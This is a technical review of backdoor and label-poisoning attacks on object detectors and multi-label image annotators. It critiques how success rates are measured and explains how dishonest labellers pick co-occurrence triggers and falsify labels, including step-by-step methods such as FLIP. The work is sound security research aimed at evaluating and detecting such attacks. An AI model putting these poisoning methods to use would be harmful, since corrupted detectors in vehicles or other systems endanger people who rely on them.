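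Results reported under the same dataset name often come from different data. Chan and colleagues used VOC 2007 for three of their attacks but combined it with VOC 2012 for the disappearance attack. On clean images, their Faster R-CNN with the disappearance backdoor has an mAP of 76.7, while those with the other three backdoors score between 66.4 and 69.6. The extra data may therefore explain some of the difference between disappearance and the other attacks on VOC. Dunnett and colleagues merged the many sign types in MTSD into broader classes and dropped every image with a sign from the catch-all class "other-sign", so their results do not describe MTSD as a whole.

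Mahmood and Elhamifar added abstract categories such as "vehicle", which took VOC from 20 labels to 35 and NUS-WIDE from 80 to 116. (They count 80 original labels in NUS-WIDE, where others count 81.) The number of labels matters for some attacks. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) reports that forcing an annotator to output every category at once was much harder on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE than on VOC.

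Researchers also differ in which objects they count. Dunnett and colleagues scale the trigger to 10% of an object's shorter side and discard any trigger smaller than 4 pixels, so they count only objects whose shorter side is at least 40 pixels. Chan and colleagues count every non-person object, however small. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 62.8% and 99.5%, although the triggers also differed in pattern and position.

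### Scoring a triggered image against false and true labels

Even mAP on clean images depends on how closely a predicted box must match the real one. Chan et al. accept a box if its IoU with the real one is at least 0.5, while Luo et al. and Dunnett et al. average mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On MS-COCO, Luo et al.'s Faster R-CNN without a backdoor scores 58.1 at the 0.5 threshold and 37.4 when averaged over the range.

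Chan and colleagues also compute average precision (AP) on images with triggers, once against the attacker's false labels and once against the true ones. Suppose the car in the street photograph carries the trigger for regional misclassification. A "person" box around it counts as correct under the false labels and wrong under the true ones. If the attack works, the detector should therefore score high against the false labels and low against the true ones.

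| Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO, regional misclassification | AP for "person" | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, true labels | 58.0 | 36.1 |
| Triggered images, false labels | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Triggered images, true labels | 23.1 | 5.3 |

The two scores against false labels are identical because those labels contain only one class, "person". The mAP of 5.3 is the most informative number here. Extra "person" boxes lower the AP for "person" but not for any other class, so mAP can fall this far only if the detector has largely stopped assigning cars, dogs and everything else to their correct classes. For disappearance attacks, the false labels cannot be used to score the target class, because the attacker has deleted all of its boxes.

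### What counts as one success

Researchers define ASR in several ways. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a defence paper by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg that re-examined Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector, gives an early definition: one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. It reports 85% accuracy on clean signs and an ASR of 99.2%, so the detector must have got fewer than 1% of the triggered signs right. This definition counts any wrong label as a success, whereas *BadNets* counted only one particular wrong label in its rates of about 90% to 94%.

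Later work on detectors mostly counts objects. Chan and colleagues put triggers on all eligible objects in an image at once. Dunnett and colleagues make a separate copy of the image for each object and put the trigger on that object alone, so triggers on neighbouring objects cannot contribute to the result.

Counting images instead of objects can change the ASR a great deal. Suppose a backdoor hides all eight cars in one street photograph and one of the two cars in another. The ASR is 90% when counted by object, but when counted by image it is 50% if every car has to vanish and 100% if one is enough.

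An annotator's output does not separate individual objects, so its ASR has to be calculated per image. Chen and colleagues count a success when the model gives the attacker's answer for the target category, whatever happens to the other categories. Mahmood and Elhamifar often attack several labels together and require all of them to flip, so changing only two of three targeted labels counts as a failure.

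They also show that a score for the target category alone can miss changes to other categories. In one example, an adversarial change meant to remove "bicycle" from an image also altered the answer for "person" once the change was strong enough. They therefore compute a second success rate that excludes attacks whose output contradicts itself, for example by reporting a wheeled vehicle but no specific kind. Papers on backdoored annotators could apply the same check.

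### One object, two labels

A detector can draw a "person" box and a "car" box around the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) may keep both, because many detectors apply it to each class separately. The usual attack success rate (ASR) for misclassification counts this as a success because the false "person" label is present.

Dunnett and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their correct class. An attacker who wants to replace the label needs a high ASR and a low TDR. The table shows their results for the regional attack from *BadDet* on MS-COCO. The last column is derived from the other two.

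| Detector | ASR | TDR | Objects reported only under the false class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | about 24% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | about 55% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | about 41% |

The attack has an almost perfect ASR on all three detectors, but on FCOS it replaced the true label for only about a quarter of the objects. On MTSD, its ASR was nearly the same with Faster R-CNN (95.7%) as with YOLOv5 (96.6%), but the TDR was 85.7% with Faster R-CNN and 3.1% with YOLOv5.

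How much a duplicate matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a car brakes for anything labelled "person", a false "person" box will make it brake whether or not there is a second box. But an attack meant to make a car drive past a stop sign may fail if the detector reports both a stop sign and a speed limit. TDR also doesn't account for which label has the higher confidence, and a system that keeps only the more confident box might still act on the false one. Dunnett and colleagues define both measures at an IoU of 0.5 but set no minimum confidence. A low confidence cut-off would raise both ASR and TDR.

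The TDR figures come from a re-run by Dunnett and colleagues, who put a trigger on only one object in each poisoned training image. Chan and colleagues had put one on every non-person object, so the detectors in the re-run had fewer triggered examples to learn from at the same nominal poisoning rate. The original experiment with Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO shows little sign of duplicates, since mAP against the true labels fell to 5.3.

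For the global attack on VOC, Chan and colleagues report an ASR of 61.5% with Faster R-CNN, yet mAP against the true labels was still 57.3, down from 66.4 on clean images. If the detector had stopped reporting the true class of 61.5% of the objects, it could have found at most 38.5% of them, and an mAP of 57.3 would be very unlikely. The comparison is rough, because ASR pools all objects while mAP gives each class equal weight, but it suggests that many objects had two labels in the original experiments too. On MTSD, Dunnett and colleagues still found such duplicates with FCOS and Faster R-CNN at a poisoning rate of 100%, so more poisoning does not always prevent them.

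### Why a fall in mAP does not prove disappearance

Some researchers judge disappearance attacks by how far mAP falls on triggered images, but mAP also falls when a detector draws extra boxes.

Two backdoored detectors can have the same AP even if one misses half of the objects and the other misses none. Suppose the test images contain ten cars. The first detector boxes five correctly and misses the rest, so its precision is perfect up to a recall of one half, its maximum, and its AP is 0.5. The second finds all ten cars, but for each one it also draws a misplaced box with a higher confidence. It reaches full recall only after 20 boxes, ten of which are wrong. Standard scoring credits each level of recall with the best precision available at that level or beyond, which here is 10/20, so its AP is also 0.5.

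Luo and colleagues relied on mAP to judge their attack. They put a white patch on randomly chosen objects in the training images, covering 1% of each object's box, and set the width and height of those boxes to zero. They then put the patch on the objects in the test images. The backdoored Faster R-CNN scored an mAP of 10.6 on these images, compared with 35.2 for a detector without the backdoor. The comparison shows that the patch itself hides very little, but not that the objects vanished.

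Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack and measured both mAP and the share of objects that the detector no longer found.

| Detector on MS-COCO | mAP on triggered images | Triggered objects no longer detected |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.9 | 29% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44% |
| DINO | 0.2 | 98% |

The attack left all three detectors with very low mAP, even though FCOS still found 71% of the objects. In the output, Dunnett and colleagues saw duplicate boxes and "phantom" boxes close to the real objects, and they think the zero-sized training boxes caused these errors.

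Their own measure of disappearance has smaller flaws. They count an object as gone when the detector no longer reports its original class, so a car now labeled a truck would count. They also don't exclude objects that a clean detector would have missed.

### Poisoning rates per image and per object

A poisoning rate of 10% can mean very different amounts of tampering. When Dunnett and colleagues run *BadDet* or their own attack, the rate is the percentage of images they poison, and they put one trigger in each poisoned image. Luo and colleagues use the percentage of objects they poison, and one image can contain several poisoned objects.

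In a set of 1,000 training images with seven objects each, the average for MS-COCO, poisoning 10% of the images with one trigger each alters 100 objects. Poisoning 10% of the objects alters 700, and if these are spread at random, about 520 of the images contain at least one. By the same reasoning, the 5% that Luo and colleagues report would affect about 30% of the images, which matters to anyone trying to find the poisoned data by inspecting a sample.

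Other attacks define the rate differently. Doan and colleagues' method pastes extra objects into empty parts of an image, and its rate is the probability of adding a triggered object to an empty grid cell. Even a rate of 100% does not always include every object, because researchers skip objects too small to carry a trigger.

Confusion over poisoning rates can affect attempts to repeat an attack. Dunnett and colleagues say that Luo and colleagues originally reported a rate of 25%, but Luo and colleagues give 5%. The backdoored Faster R-CNN in the re-run had an mAP of only 20.4 on clean images, compared with the 36.9 that Luo and colleagues measured, possibly because of heavier poisoning. The re-run is therefore weak evidence about how well the original attack hides objects, but it still shows that mAP and disappearance can diverge, since both were measured on the same detectors.

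### The errors a clean annotator makes anyway

When the trigger is a patch, a researcher can test the same photograph with and without it. This is impossible with the label-only attacks of Chen and colleagues, because their trigger is part of the scene. In their main test on MS-COCO, the attacker tries to make the annotation model miss a traffic light when a person and a car are also present. A model without the backdoor also misses some traffic lights, so a miss alone doesn't show that the attack worked.

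Chen and colleagues measured how often models trained on clean data made the attacker's error on images with the trigger. Depending on the dataset, the rate was 9% to 10% for ML-Decoder and 24% to 37% for ML-GCN. They therefore tested the backdoored models only on images that the clean model had got right.

The correction is large for ML-GCN on MS-COCO. Of 100 images with the trigger, the clean model fails on about 37. The backdoored model makes the attacker's error on 96.1% of the other 63, or about 61 images. If it also failed on the 37, the uncorrected ASR would be 98%, but the clean model would make more than a third of those errors too.

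Filtering does not remove all ordinary error. Two clean models trained separately make somewhat different mistakes, so a second clean model would also fail on a few of the 63 filtered images. Testing one on those images would show how many.

### Checking a reported success rate

- Which objects or images are in the denominator? The authors may have left out small objects, or images that a clean model gets wrong.
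- Does a success mean one object, one image with at least one error, or one image with every intended error?
- What IoU and confidence must a box reach?
- For misclassification, is there a TDR or a score against the true labels? Without one, the detector may be reporting both classes.
- For disappearance, did the authors count missing objects or only report a fall in mAP? If they counted, did they treat mislabelled objects as missing?
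- How often does a clean model make the same error on the same triggered images?
- Is the poisoning rate a share of images or of objects, and how many triggers does each poisoned image contain?
- Which version of the model does the figure describe? Chen and colleagues advertise an ASR of 98%, but that is the highest value ML-GCN reached at any point in training on MS-COCO. The victim decides when to stop training, and the version with the best clean mAP, which a victim would normally keep, reached 96.1%. For ML-Decoder the two figures are 95.0% and 89.1%.

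## Can an annotation model be backdoored by changing labels alone?

Chen and colleagues showed that a dishonest labelling contractor can backdoor an annotation model by changing only the training labels. The contractor picks a combination of categories that already occurs in the training photographs, such as a person, a car and a traffic light, and falsifies the labels of every photograph that contains it. A model trained on those labels then usually makes the attacker's chosen error when the combination appears. Because the combination is ordinary, the model also makes the error when no attacker is trying to trigger it, so the backdoor is easier to notice than one with an artificial trigger.

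### From counting categories to a trained backdoor

The attacker first chooses a combination of categories as the trigger. MS-COCO's 80 categories form 2<sup>80</sup> possible combinations, but no photograph in the dataset contains more than 18 categories and most contain only a few, so the attacker discards the long combinations. They then count how many training photographs contain each remaining combination and discard those that are too rare or too common. This attacker cannot add images, so if 1.5% of the photographs contain the chosen combination, they can poison at most 1.5% of the training set. From the rest, the attacker picks the combination that would do the most damage. For a self-driving car, Chen and colleagues suggest pedestrian, car and traffic light.

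Next, the attacker falsifies the labels of every photograph that contains all the trigger's categories, and labels the others correctly. The model owner then trains the annotator as usual, without the attacker's involvement.

The false labels work because they teach the annotation model a relation between categories. Suppose the attacker deletes the "traffic light" label from every training photograph that also shows a person and a car. No photograph then has all three labels. Because annotation models learn which categories occur together, this one can learn that a person and a car together rule out a traffic light.

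To use the backdoor, the attacker needs an image that contains an object from each of the trigger's categories. The objects' shape, size and position don't matter, so if the categories are person and car, any person and any car will work.

### The three errors

The attacker can make the annotation model miss a category, report one that is absent, or replace one with another. The table shows each attack on the street photograph from the earlier sections.

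| Attack | Labels in the poisoned training data |
|---|---|
| None | person; car; traffic light |
| Disappearance | person; car |
| Generation | person; car; traffic light; truck |
| Misclassification | person; truck; traffic light |

An annotation model gives one answer per category for the whole image, so an attacker can't hide one car in a street scene without hiding them all. Misclassifying a car as a truck means removing "car" and adding "truck", since nothing in the output connects the two labels.

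### How often the attack succeeded

Chen and colleagues tested the disappearance attack on the attention-based ML-Decoder and the graph-based ML-GCN. On both VOC datasets, the trigger was a person and a car together, and the attacker removed the label "car" from 5% of the training images. On MS-COCO, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker removed "traffic light" from about 1.5% of the training images. The success rates exclude test images that a clean model got wrong.

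| Dataset and annotator | mAP without backdoor | mAP with backdoor | Clean model's errors on triggered images | ASR, version with best mAP | Highest ASR during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, ML-Decoder | 95.2 | 93.7 | 9.4% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| VOC 2007, ML-GCN | 90.8 | 89.9 | 23.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012, ML-Decoder | 95.0 | 93.5 | 10.4% | 85.5% | 91.9% |
| VOC 2012, ML-GCN | 90.1 | 89.2 | 27.8% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
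| MS-COCO, ML-Decoder | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| MS-COCO, ML-GCN | 82.6 | 82.3 | 36.6% | 96.1% | 98.2% |

In the model versions a victim would normally keep, the attack succeeded on 85% to 96% of images, and mAP fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Stopping training early would not have helped. When Chen and colleagues tracked ML-Decoder's training on MS-COCO, the attack's success rate levelled off in the same epoch as the model's ordinary accuracy.

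They conclude that ML-GCN is more vulnerable than ML-Decoder. They attribute this to its graph of related categories, which comes from clean data. In that data, a person and a car appear together more often than a person, a car and a traffic light do, so an answer without the traffic light is consistent with the graph. This could explain the result on MS-COCO, but on VOC 2012 ML-GCN did no worse than ML-Decoder in the versions with the best mAP. ML-GCN also makes many more mistakes without a backdoor, and filtering the test images doesn't remove all of them, so part of the gap may be ordinary error.

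The evidence for the other two attacks is weaker. Chen and colleagues ran both on ML-Decoder with MS-COCO, adding "truck" in the generation attack and replacing "traffic light" with "truck" in the misclassification attack. They show the results only as training curves and call them satisfactory. They chose "truck" because it is the category most closely related to the trigger, so trucks really do appear in many of these street scenes. A fair test would exclude those scenes, but Chen and colleagues do not say that they did this.

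### A television on a car, and a topic in the news

Chen and colleagues also tried a trigger that rarely occurs in real photographs. From VOC 2012 they took 231 images labelled only "car" and 83 labelled only "tvmonitor". They pasted a television, scaled to a ninth of the image's size, into the top left corner of each car image and labelled the result only "tvmonitor". At a poisoning rate of 4%, ML-Decoder missed the car in 91.8% of test images altered in a similar way.

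They conclude that an attacker who can add images to the training set can use any combination as a trigger. But such an attacker no longer relies on labels alone, and the experiment doesn't establish that the combination was the trigger. Every poisoned image had a rectangle pasted into the same corner, so the annotator may have learned to react to the rectangle's edges. Chen and colleagues don't describe a test that would distinguish the two explanations, such as pasting a different object into the corner or photographing a real television next to a car.

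A third experiment used RCV1, a collection of more than 800,000 news stories, each labeled with one or more of 103 topics. The trigger was the combination of topics M141, M14 and MCAT, and the attacker removed MCAT. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded on 91.6% of stories, so the method is not limited to images.

But these three topics are nested. MCAT stands for markets, M14 for commodity markets and M141 for soft commodities, such as coffee and sugar. A story about coffee prices belongs to all three, so the trigger is effectively a single topic, soft commodities. The backdoor stops the model from labeling stories on that topic as markets. A simple check for stories labeled with a subtopic but not its parent would find both the false labels and the model's errors.

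### An earlier attack with everyday objects as triggers

Lin, Xu and colleagues had built triggers from ordinary objects three years earlier, in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (2020). Their attacker trains the model and hands it to the user. In one example, a face-recognition model identifies two people correctly when each is alone but reports a third person when both are in the picture.

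Most classifier datasets contain few natural images of such combinations, so Lin and colleagues made them by joining two pictures. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, to label an image "bird" when it contained both an aeroplane and a car. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, but a program that scans models for backdoors recovered a trigger that looked like a straight line. The classifier had learned to detect the seam between the two half-images and made little use of what they showed.

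Lin and colleagues then added correctly labeled images made by joining pictures of two objects from the same class, so that a seam no longer indicated the label "bird". The ASR fell to 80.8%, and the scanner no longer found the backdoor. Chen and colleagues mention no comparable control images in their description of the television test.

Attacking detectors didn't require joining pictures, because many training photographs already contain several objects. Lin and colleagues searched MS-COCO for people holding umbrellas over their heads and trained YOLOv3 to report a traffic light there. Average precision on the false traffic lights, which is not the share of triggers that worked, was 0.769 when the model was trained only on natural photographs and 0.727 when it was trained on joined pictures. The backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Other triggers scored lower,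 for example a person with a dog reported as a motorcycle on VOC (0.654) and a keyboard with a mouse reported as a toaster on the ILSVRC dataset (0.521).

The attack on the detector trained on natural photographs needed only false annotations. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that all earlier methods, including that one, required modified images, and they call their own attack the first to leave the images untouched. Their work added an attacker who can access only the labels, a procedure for choosing the trigger, and the first tests on annotation models.

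The detector attack can also use the arrangement of objects. The umbrella has to be above the person, and the attacker can check this from the positions of the boxes. A label-only attack on an annotator can't use arrangement, because the labels record only that a person and an umbrella are somewhere in the photograph.

### A trigger that turns up without an attacker

Most backdoors go unnoticed because the user's test images don't contain the trigger. But Chen and colleagues' trigger has to be common in the training data, so it will be about as common in test photographs from the same source. Of 10,000 photographs like those in MS-COCO, about 150 would show a person, a car and a traffic light. At the measured rates, ML-Decoder would miss the traffic light in roughly 120 to 135 of them, even if nobody tried to activate the backdoor.

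Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* that this is not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker can't activate the error by slightly altering an arbitrary clean image and has to rely on images that already contain the trigger. The objection is partly right. To activate the backdoor with a photograph of an empty junction, the attacker would have to add a person and a car. They could do so by editing the photograph or by walking and driving into the camera's view, so they have some control. But they can't stop the backdoor from activating for everyone else.

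A contractor who misunderstood the instructions and left traffic lights unlabelled in busy streets would produce the same training labels, and therefore a model that behaves the same way. The attack is best described as a deliberate, systematic label error. It still fits the definition of a backdoor, since the model follows a hidden rule with a trigger the attacker chose, but the more carefully the owner tests the model, the more likely they are to find that rule.

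It is also unclear whether the backdoor affects images that contain only part of the trigger. Chen and colleagues write that the annotator answers normally on any image without the full combination, but the published figures for clean images are averages over the whole test set. The error rate on photographs with a traffic light and a car but no person would show whether it does.

### Testing each category separately

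Chen and colleagues say that a model owner would struggle to find the backdoor by checking the annotator's performance, because mAP barely changes. But the attack mainly damages one category, and with VOC's 20 categories, a 1.5-point fall in mAP is equivalent to a 30-point fall in just one. On VOC 2007, ML-Decoder's overall recall also fell from 92.4% to 87.8% while its precision rose slightly, as one would expect if the model had begun to miss cars.

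In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on both VOC datasets at a 5% poisoning rate. Their success rates of 87.5% and 85.2% are close to the original ones. They also measured the category that the attack removes and compared it with the same category under their own, less damaging attack.

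| Dataset | Attack | ASR | mAP, all categories | Average precision, affected category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | Chen and colleagues | 87.5% | 91.8 | 74.8 |
| VOC 2007 | Xu and colleagues | 67.5% | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| VOC 2012 | Chen and colleagues | 85.2% | 91.3 | 72.6 |
| VOC 2012 | Xu and colleagues | 70.1% | 93.7 | 93.4 |

Chen and colleagues' attack lowered performance by about 2 points overall but by around 20 in the affected category. An owner who tested each category separately would probably notice the larger drop, just as testing each sign type would have revealed the drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs in *BadNets*.

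The attacker can't easily avoid this loss. Suppose 15% of a user's photographs contain a car and 5% contain both a car and a person. If the trigger is a person and a car together, it affects a third of the photographs with cars, and an annotator that misses most of the cars in that third must score badly on "car". A rarer combination would do less damage but leave the attacker with fewer images to poison.

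A test of each category only works if the test labels are correct. If the same contractor labelled the training and test photographs, both sets would contain the false labels, and the evaluation would count every traffic light the model missed as a right answer. The owner therefore needs an independent party to label at least a sample of the test photographs. Neither team examined this case, though it could easily arise when a company outsources its labelling.

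### Why one label per image makes the attack harder

In a classifier's training set, each image has one label, so the attacker has no combinations of labels to choose from. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, point out that on such a dataset Chen and colleagues' attack amounts to picking random images of one class and relabelling them as another. If the attacker relabels random trucks as deer, nothing distinguishes those trucks from the rest, so the classifier has no trigger to learn and mostly gets worse at recognising trucks.

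The attacker therefore has to choose which images to relabel by something other than their class, and must be able to produce that trigger in other images later. Researchers have found three ways to do this.

Jha and colleagues start with a trigger, such as a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and search for false labels that will make a classifier respond to it. The images in the training set never contain the pattern. Their method, FLIP, has three steps:

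- The attacker trains a classifier with a conventional backdoor, using images that do contain the pattern, and saves its weights at many points during training.
- The attacker looks for labels for the unaltered images that would change the weights in the same way. From a saved set of weights θ<sub>k</sub>, one training step on the conventional poisoned data leads to θ<sub>k+1</sub>, and one step on the unaltered images with the new labels leads to φ<sub>k+1</sub>. The search minimises ‖θ<sub>k+1</sub> − φ<sub>k+1</sub>‖² / ‖θ<sub>k+1</sub> − θ<sub>k</sub>‖², the squared distance between the two results relative to the size of the conventional step.
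- The search produces a score for every class on every image. The attacker changes the labels of the images where a wrong class beats the right one by the most.

On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 labels (2%) made a classifier assign the attacker's class to 99.4% of trucks with the wave pattern. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Relabelling random trucks required roughly ten times as many false labels. With a trigger of three altered pixels and the same number of false labels, FLIP worked only 21.2% of the time.

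The labels can also come from another model. Developers often train a small "student" classifier on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and researchers had thought this safe because the student trains only on clean images. Jha and colleagues trained a student this way with a conventionally backdoored teacher, and it responded to the trigger 0.2% of the time. But a version of FLIP that alters the probabilities the teacher assigns to each class did transfer the backdoor.

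Rong and colleagues instead define the trigger by a few pixels that every image already has. On CIFAR-10, they compute a weighted sum of the nine pixel values in the bottom right corner, using fixed weights, and relabel the 5% of training images with the highest sums as the attacker's class. Some test images have a high enough sum by chance, and the attacker slightly changes the corner of the others. The researchers report the two cases separately. A classifier without the backdoor would predict the attacker's class about 10% of the time.

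| Dataset and classifier | ASR, trigger occurs naturally | ASR, attacker adds the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked better on images that contained the trigger by chance than on images the attacker had altered. Rong and colleagues' criticism of Chen and colleagues therefore applies in part to their own attack, which lets the attacker activate the error in a chosen image but also affects users who are not targets.

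Xu and colleagues train a neural network to find a suitable feature, such as a certain background colour. The feature has to occur in real images, be clearly present or absent, and be unrelated to the classes. One part of the network ranks the training images by how strongly they show the feature, and the attacker relabels the top-ranked ones. Another part redraws any test image to include the feature. Averaged over six datasets, the attack succeeded 92.1% of the time with 0.5% of the images poisoned, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On the annotators in the VOC tests above, the attack succeeded less often than Chen and colleagues' simpler method but barely reduced performance on the affected category.

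Xu and colleagues also found FLIP much weaker than its published results suggest. In their tests, raising its success rate above 50% often lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. However, the 99.4% success rate is only for triggered trucks and an attacker who knows the victim's architecture. Xu and colleagues put the trigger on images from every other class and also tested FLIP without that knowledge. Even in Jha and colleagues' own experiments, 1,000 false labels gave success rates of 81.2% on a ResNet-18 and 48.0% on a VGG network.

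FLIP also takes far more preparation than Chen and colleagues' attack on annotation models. In their main experiments, Jha and colleagues trained 50 backdoored classifiers before changing any labels. An attacker using Chen and colleagues' method only has to count which categories occur together.

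## How do correlations between labels help and hinder the attacker?

Annotation models learn which objects tend to appear together, and an attacker uses counts of the same correlations to pick a combination of categories. These correlations help the attacker because a model that treats a car as evidence about traffic lights can learn a false version of that relation, and because a false label is hard to spot when it fits the other labels on the image. But photographs that contain only part of the combination keep their correct labels, and training on them teaches the model the opposite of what the attacker wants.

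### Co-occurrence as a conditional probability

The table gives invented counts for a set of 10,000 photographs. Each row counts every photograph that contains at least the categories listed.

| Categories present | Photographs |
|---|---|
| person | 5,400 |
| car | 1,200 |
| traffic light | 500 |
| person, car | 900 |
| person, traffic light | 250 |
| car, traffic light | 300 |
| person, car, traffic light | 150 |
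| person, car, traffic light, truck | 60 |
| person, car, traffic light, dog | 3 |

The probability of the label "car" given the label "traffic light", written P(car | traffic light), is the share of photographs with a traffic light that also contain a car. Here it is 300/500, or 60%. The reverse, P(traffic light | car), is 300/1,200, or 25%. The two differ because cars are more common than traffic lights.

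A high conditional probability doesn't always mean that two categories are related. P(person | traffic light) is 50%, but 54% of all the photographs contain a person, so a traffic light makes a person slightly less likely. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, correct for this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

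The correlation between two categories is zero if they are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together. In the invented data, it is 0.46 for car and traffic light, and −0.02 for person and traffic light.

### How annotators come to rely on it

Graph-based annotators build label co-occurrence into the model. *Multi-Label Image Recognition with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2019; a different Chen from the author of the label-only attack) introduced ML-GCN, which counts how often each pair of labels occurs together in the training set and converts the counts to conditional probabilities. It then links one label to another if the probability of the second given the first is at least 0.4. In the invented data, "traffic light" links to "car" and "person", and "car" links to "person", but "person" links to neither.

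Each category starts as a word vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its name. Two network layers mix each vector with those of the linked categories. The category's own vector makes up 80% of the mix, and its neighbours share the other 20%. The layers output a set of weights for recognising each category, which the model multiplies by a summary of the image to get a score. The weights for "traffic light" therefore depend partly on the vectors for "car" and "person".

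*ML-Decoder* (Ridnik, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) has no such graph. It gives each category a query, a vector that the model compares with every region of the image to gather relevant features. An earlier design also let the queries exchange information. Ridnik and colleagues removed that step because it changed the queries in the same way for every image, and accuracy on MS-COCO stayed at 88.1 mAP. The "traffic light" query can still draw on any region, including one with a car, if that helps predict the training labels.

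Context often helps a model identify objects. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*, give the example of a board that is probably a snowboard in a snowy scene and a skateboard in a street. But context also causes errors without any attacker. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Correlative and Discriminative Label Grouping for Multi-Label Visual Prompt Tuning*, show a model reporting a dog that isn't there because the image contains a frisbee. They attribute the error to the high value of P(dog | frisbee), 0.23. A generation attack causes the same kind of error deliberately.

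Newer models have this weakness too. Gairola and colleagues tested five model families on MS-COCO photographs, and all five recognised objects less well among atypical neighbours than among typical ones. The drop ranged from 5.4 points for Co-DINO, a detector, to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Larger models had a smaller gap, but it did not disappear. Photographs with odd combinations of objects may also be harder for other reasons, so the researchers generated synthetic scenes in which they could control the neighbours, and they found gaps there as well.

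### Choosing which label to falsify

Chen and colleagues, who built the label-only attack, choose the false label by how strongly each category is correlated with the trigger. The attacker removes the least correlated category to make an object disappear and adds the most correlated one to make an object appear.

They measure the tie as P(A | B), where A is the appearance of the category and B the appearance of the trigger. For a category that belongs to the trigger, this would always be 1, so the rule only makes sense if B means the trigger's other categories. On the invented counts, it gives:

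| Candidate | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove traffic light, given person and car | 150/900 | 17% |
| Remove person, given car and traffic light | 150/300 | 50% |
| Remove car, given person and traffic light | 150/250 | 60% |
| Add truck, given all three | 60/150 | 40% |
| Add dog, given all three | 3/150 | 2% |

The attacker removes "traffic light" or adds "truck", as Chen and colleagues did on MS-COCO. They argue that such changes are less likely to stand out when someone inspects the data. Of the 900 photographs with a person and a car, 750 have no traffic light, so an inspector who reads only the labels sees a common combination, though one who opens the photograph can still see the traffic light.

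The removal rule has a drawback for the attacker. With a trigger of two categories, it always removes the rarer one, because both probabilities have the same numerator. This is why Chen and colleagues removed "car" rather than "person" on VOC. But the same number of false labels affects a larger share of a rare category's photographs. In the example, removing "traffic light" falsifies the labels of 30% of that category's photographs, while removing "person" would falsify less than 3%. The change that is hardest to notice in a single photograph is therefore easier to notice when the owner tests each category separately.

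The rule for additions has a different drawback, which is that some photographs already contain the object being added. Of the 150 photographs with the trigger, 60 already contain a truck, so only 90 get a false label. Adding "dog" instead would give 147 a false label, but those labels would look much stranger. Chen and colleagues don't report success rates for other choices of target, so we can't tell from their results how much the rule contributes to the attack.

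### A trigger that includes its own target

In the disappearance attacks, the category that the attacker removes is part of the trigger. On MS-COCO, the model therefore has to treat the person and the car as the real trigger and leave out a traffic light beside them, even when it is clearly visible. On VOC, it has to leave out a car whenever there is a person.

The 750 photographs that show a person and a car but no traffic light fit the false rule without any tampering. They probably help the attacker only a little, since a model can label them correctly just by detecting no traffic light. The model has to learn from the 150 falsified photographs to ignore a traffic light that is present.

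In the generation attack, "truck" is outside the trigger, so the model has to recognise all three trigger categories before it reports a false truck. With the same trigger, the other attack requires the model to check for only two other objects. Photographs with a person and a car but no traffic light keep their correct truck labels, so they hinder the attacker in the generation attack.

### Why longer triggers work less well

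Chen and colleagues tested five triggers on MS-COCO using ML-Decoder. The triggers combined two to six categories, and each had 280 poisoned images. The attack became less successful as the number of categories in the trigger increased.

They explain that a longer combination has more subsets, and that images containing only a subset keep their correct labels. In the invented data, 500 photographs contain a traffic light. The attacker falsifies the 150 that also have a person and a car, which leaves 350 correct ones:

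- 150 with a car but no person
- 100 with a person but no car
- 100 with neither

Correctly labelled photographs that contain only some of the trigger categories train the model to still label a traffic light when it is next to a car or a person. With a two-category trigger, the only correctly labelled photographs of the target are those without the other category. With six categories, the target can appear in correctly labelled photographs with any of 31 incomplete sets of the other five.

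The number of subsets can't be the whole explanation. If the attacker falsifies 280 photographs of a target category, the number of correct ones left is the same however long the trigger is, but their resemblance to the falsified ones changes. With a six-category trigger, some correct photographs may lack only one of the trigger's objects, perhaps a small one, and the model has to detect that it is missing.

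The experiment is also limited because it used only one trigger per length, so the categories changed along with the length. If the 280 images were all the images that contained each combination, the two-category trigger was an unusual pair, while the six-category trigger may have been an ordinary cluttered scene. An unusual pair could be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to length.

Even so, the result suggests a trade-off. A longer combination is usually rarer, so it activates the backdoor by accident less often and does less damage to the target category, but it is also harder for the model to learn.

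### Does the label graph make ML-GCN easier to attack?

On two of the three datasets, the label-only attack succeeded more often against ML-GCN than against ML-Decoder. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that this is because ML-GCN uses a graph taken from clean samples, but ML-GCN's design gives reasons to doubt that explanation.

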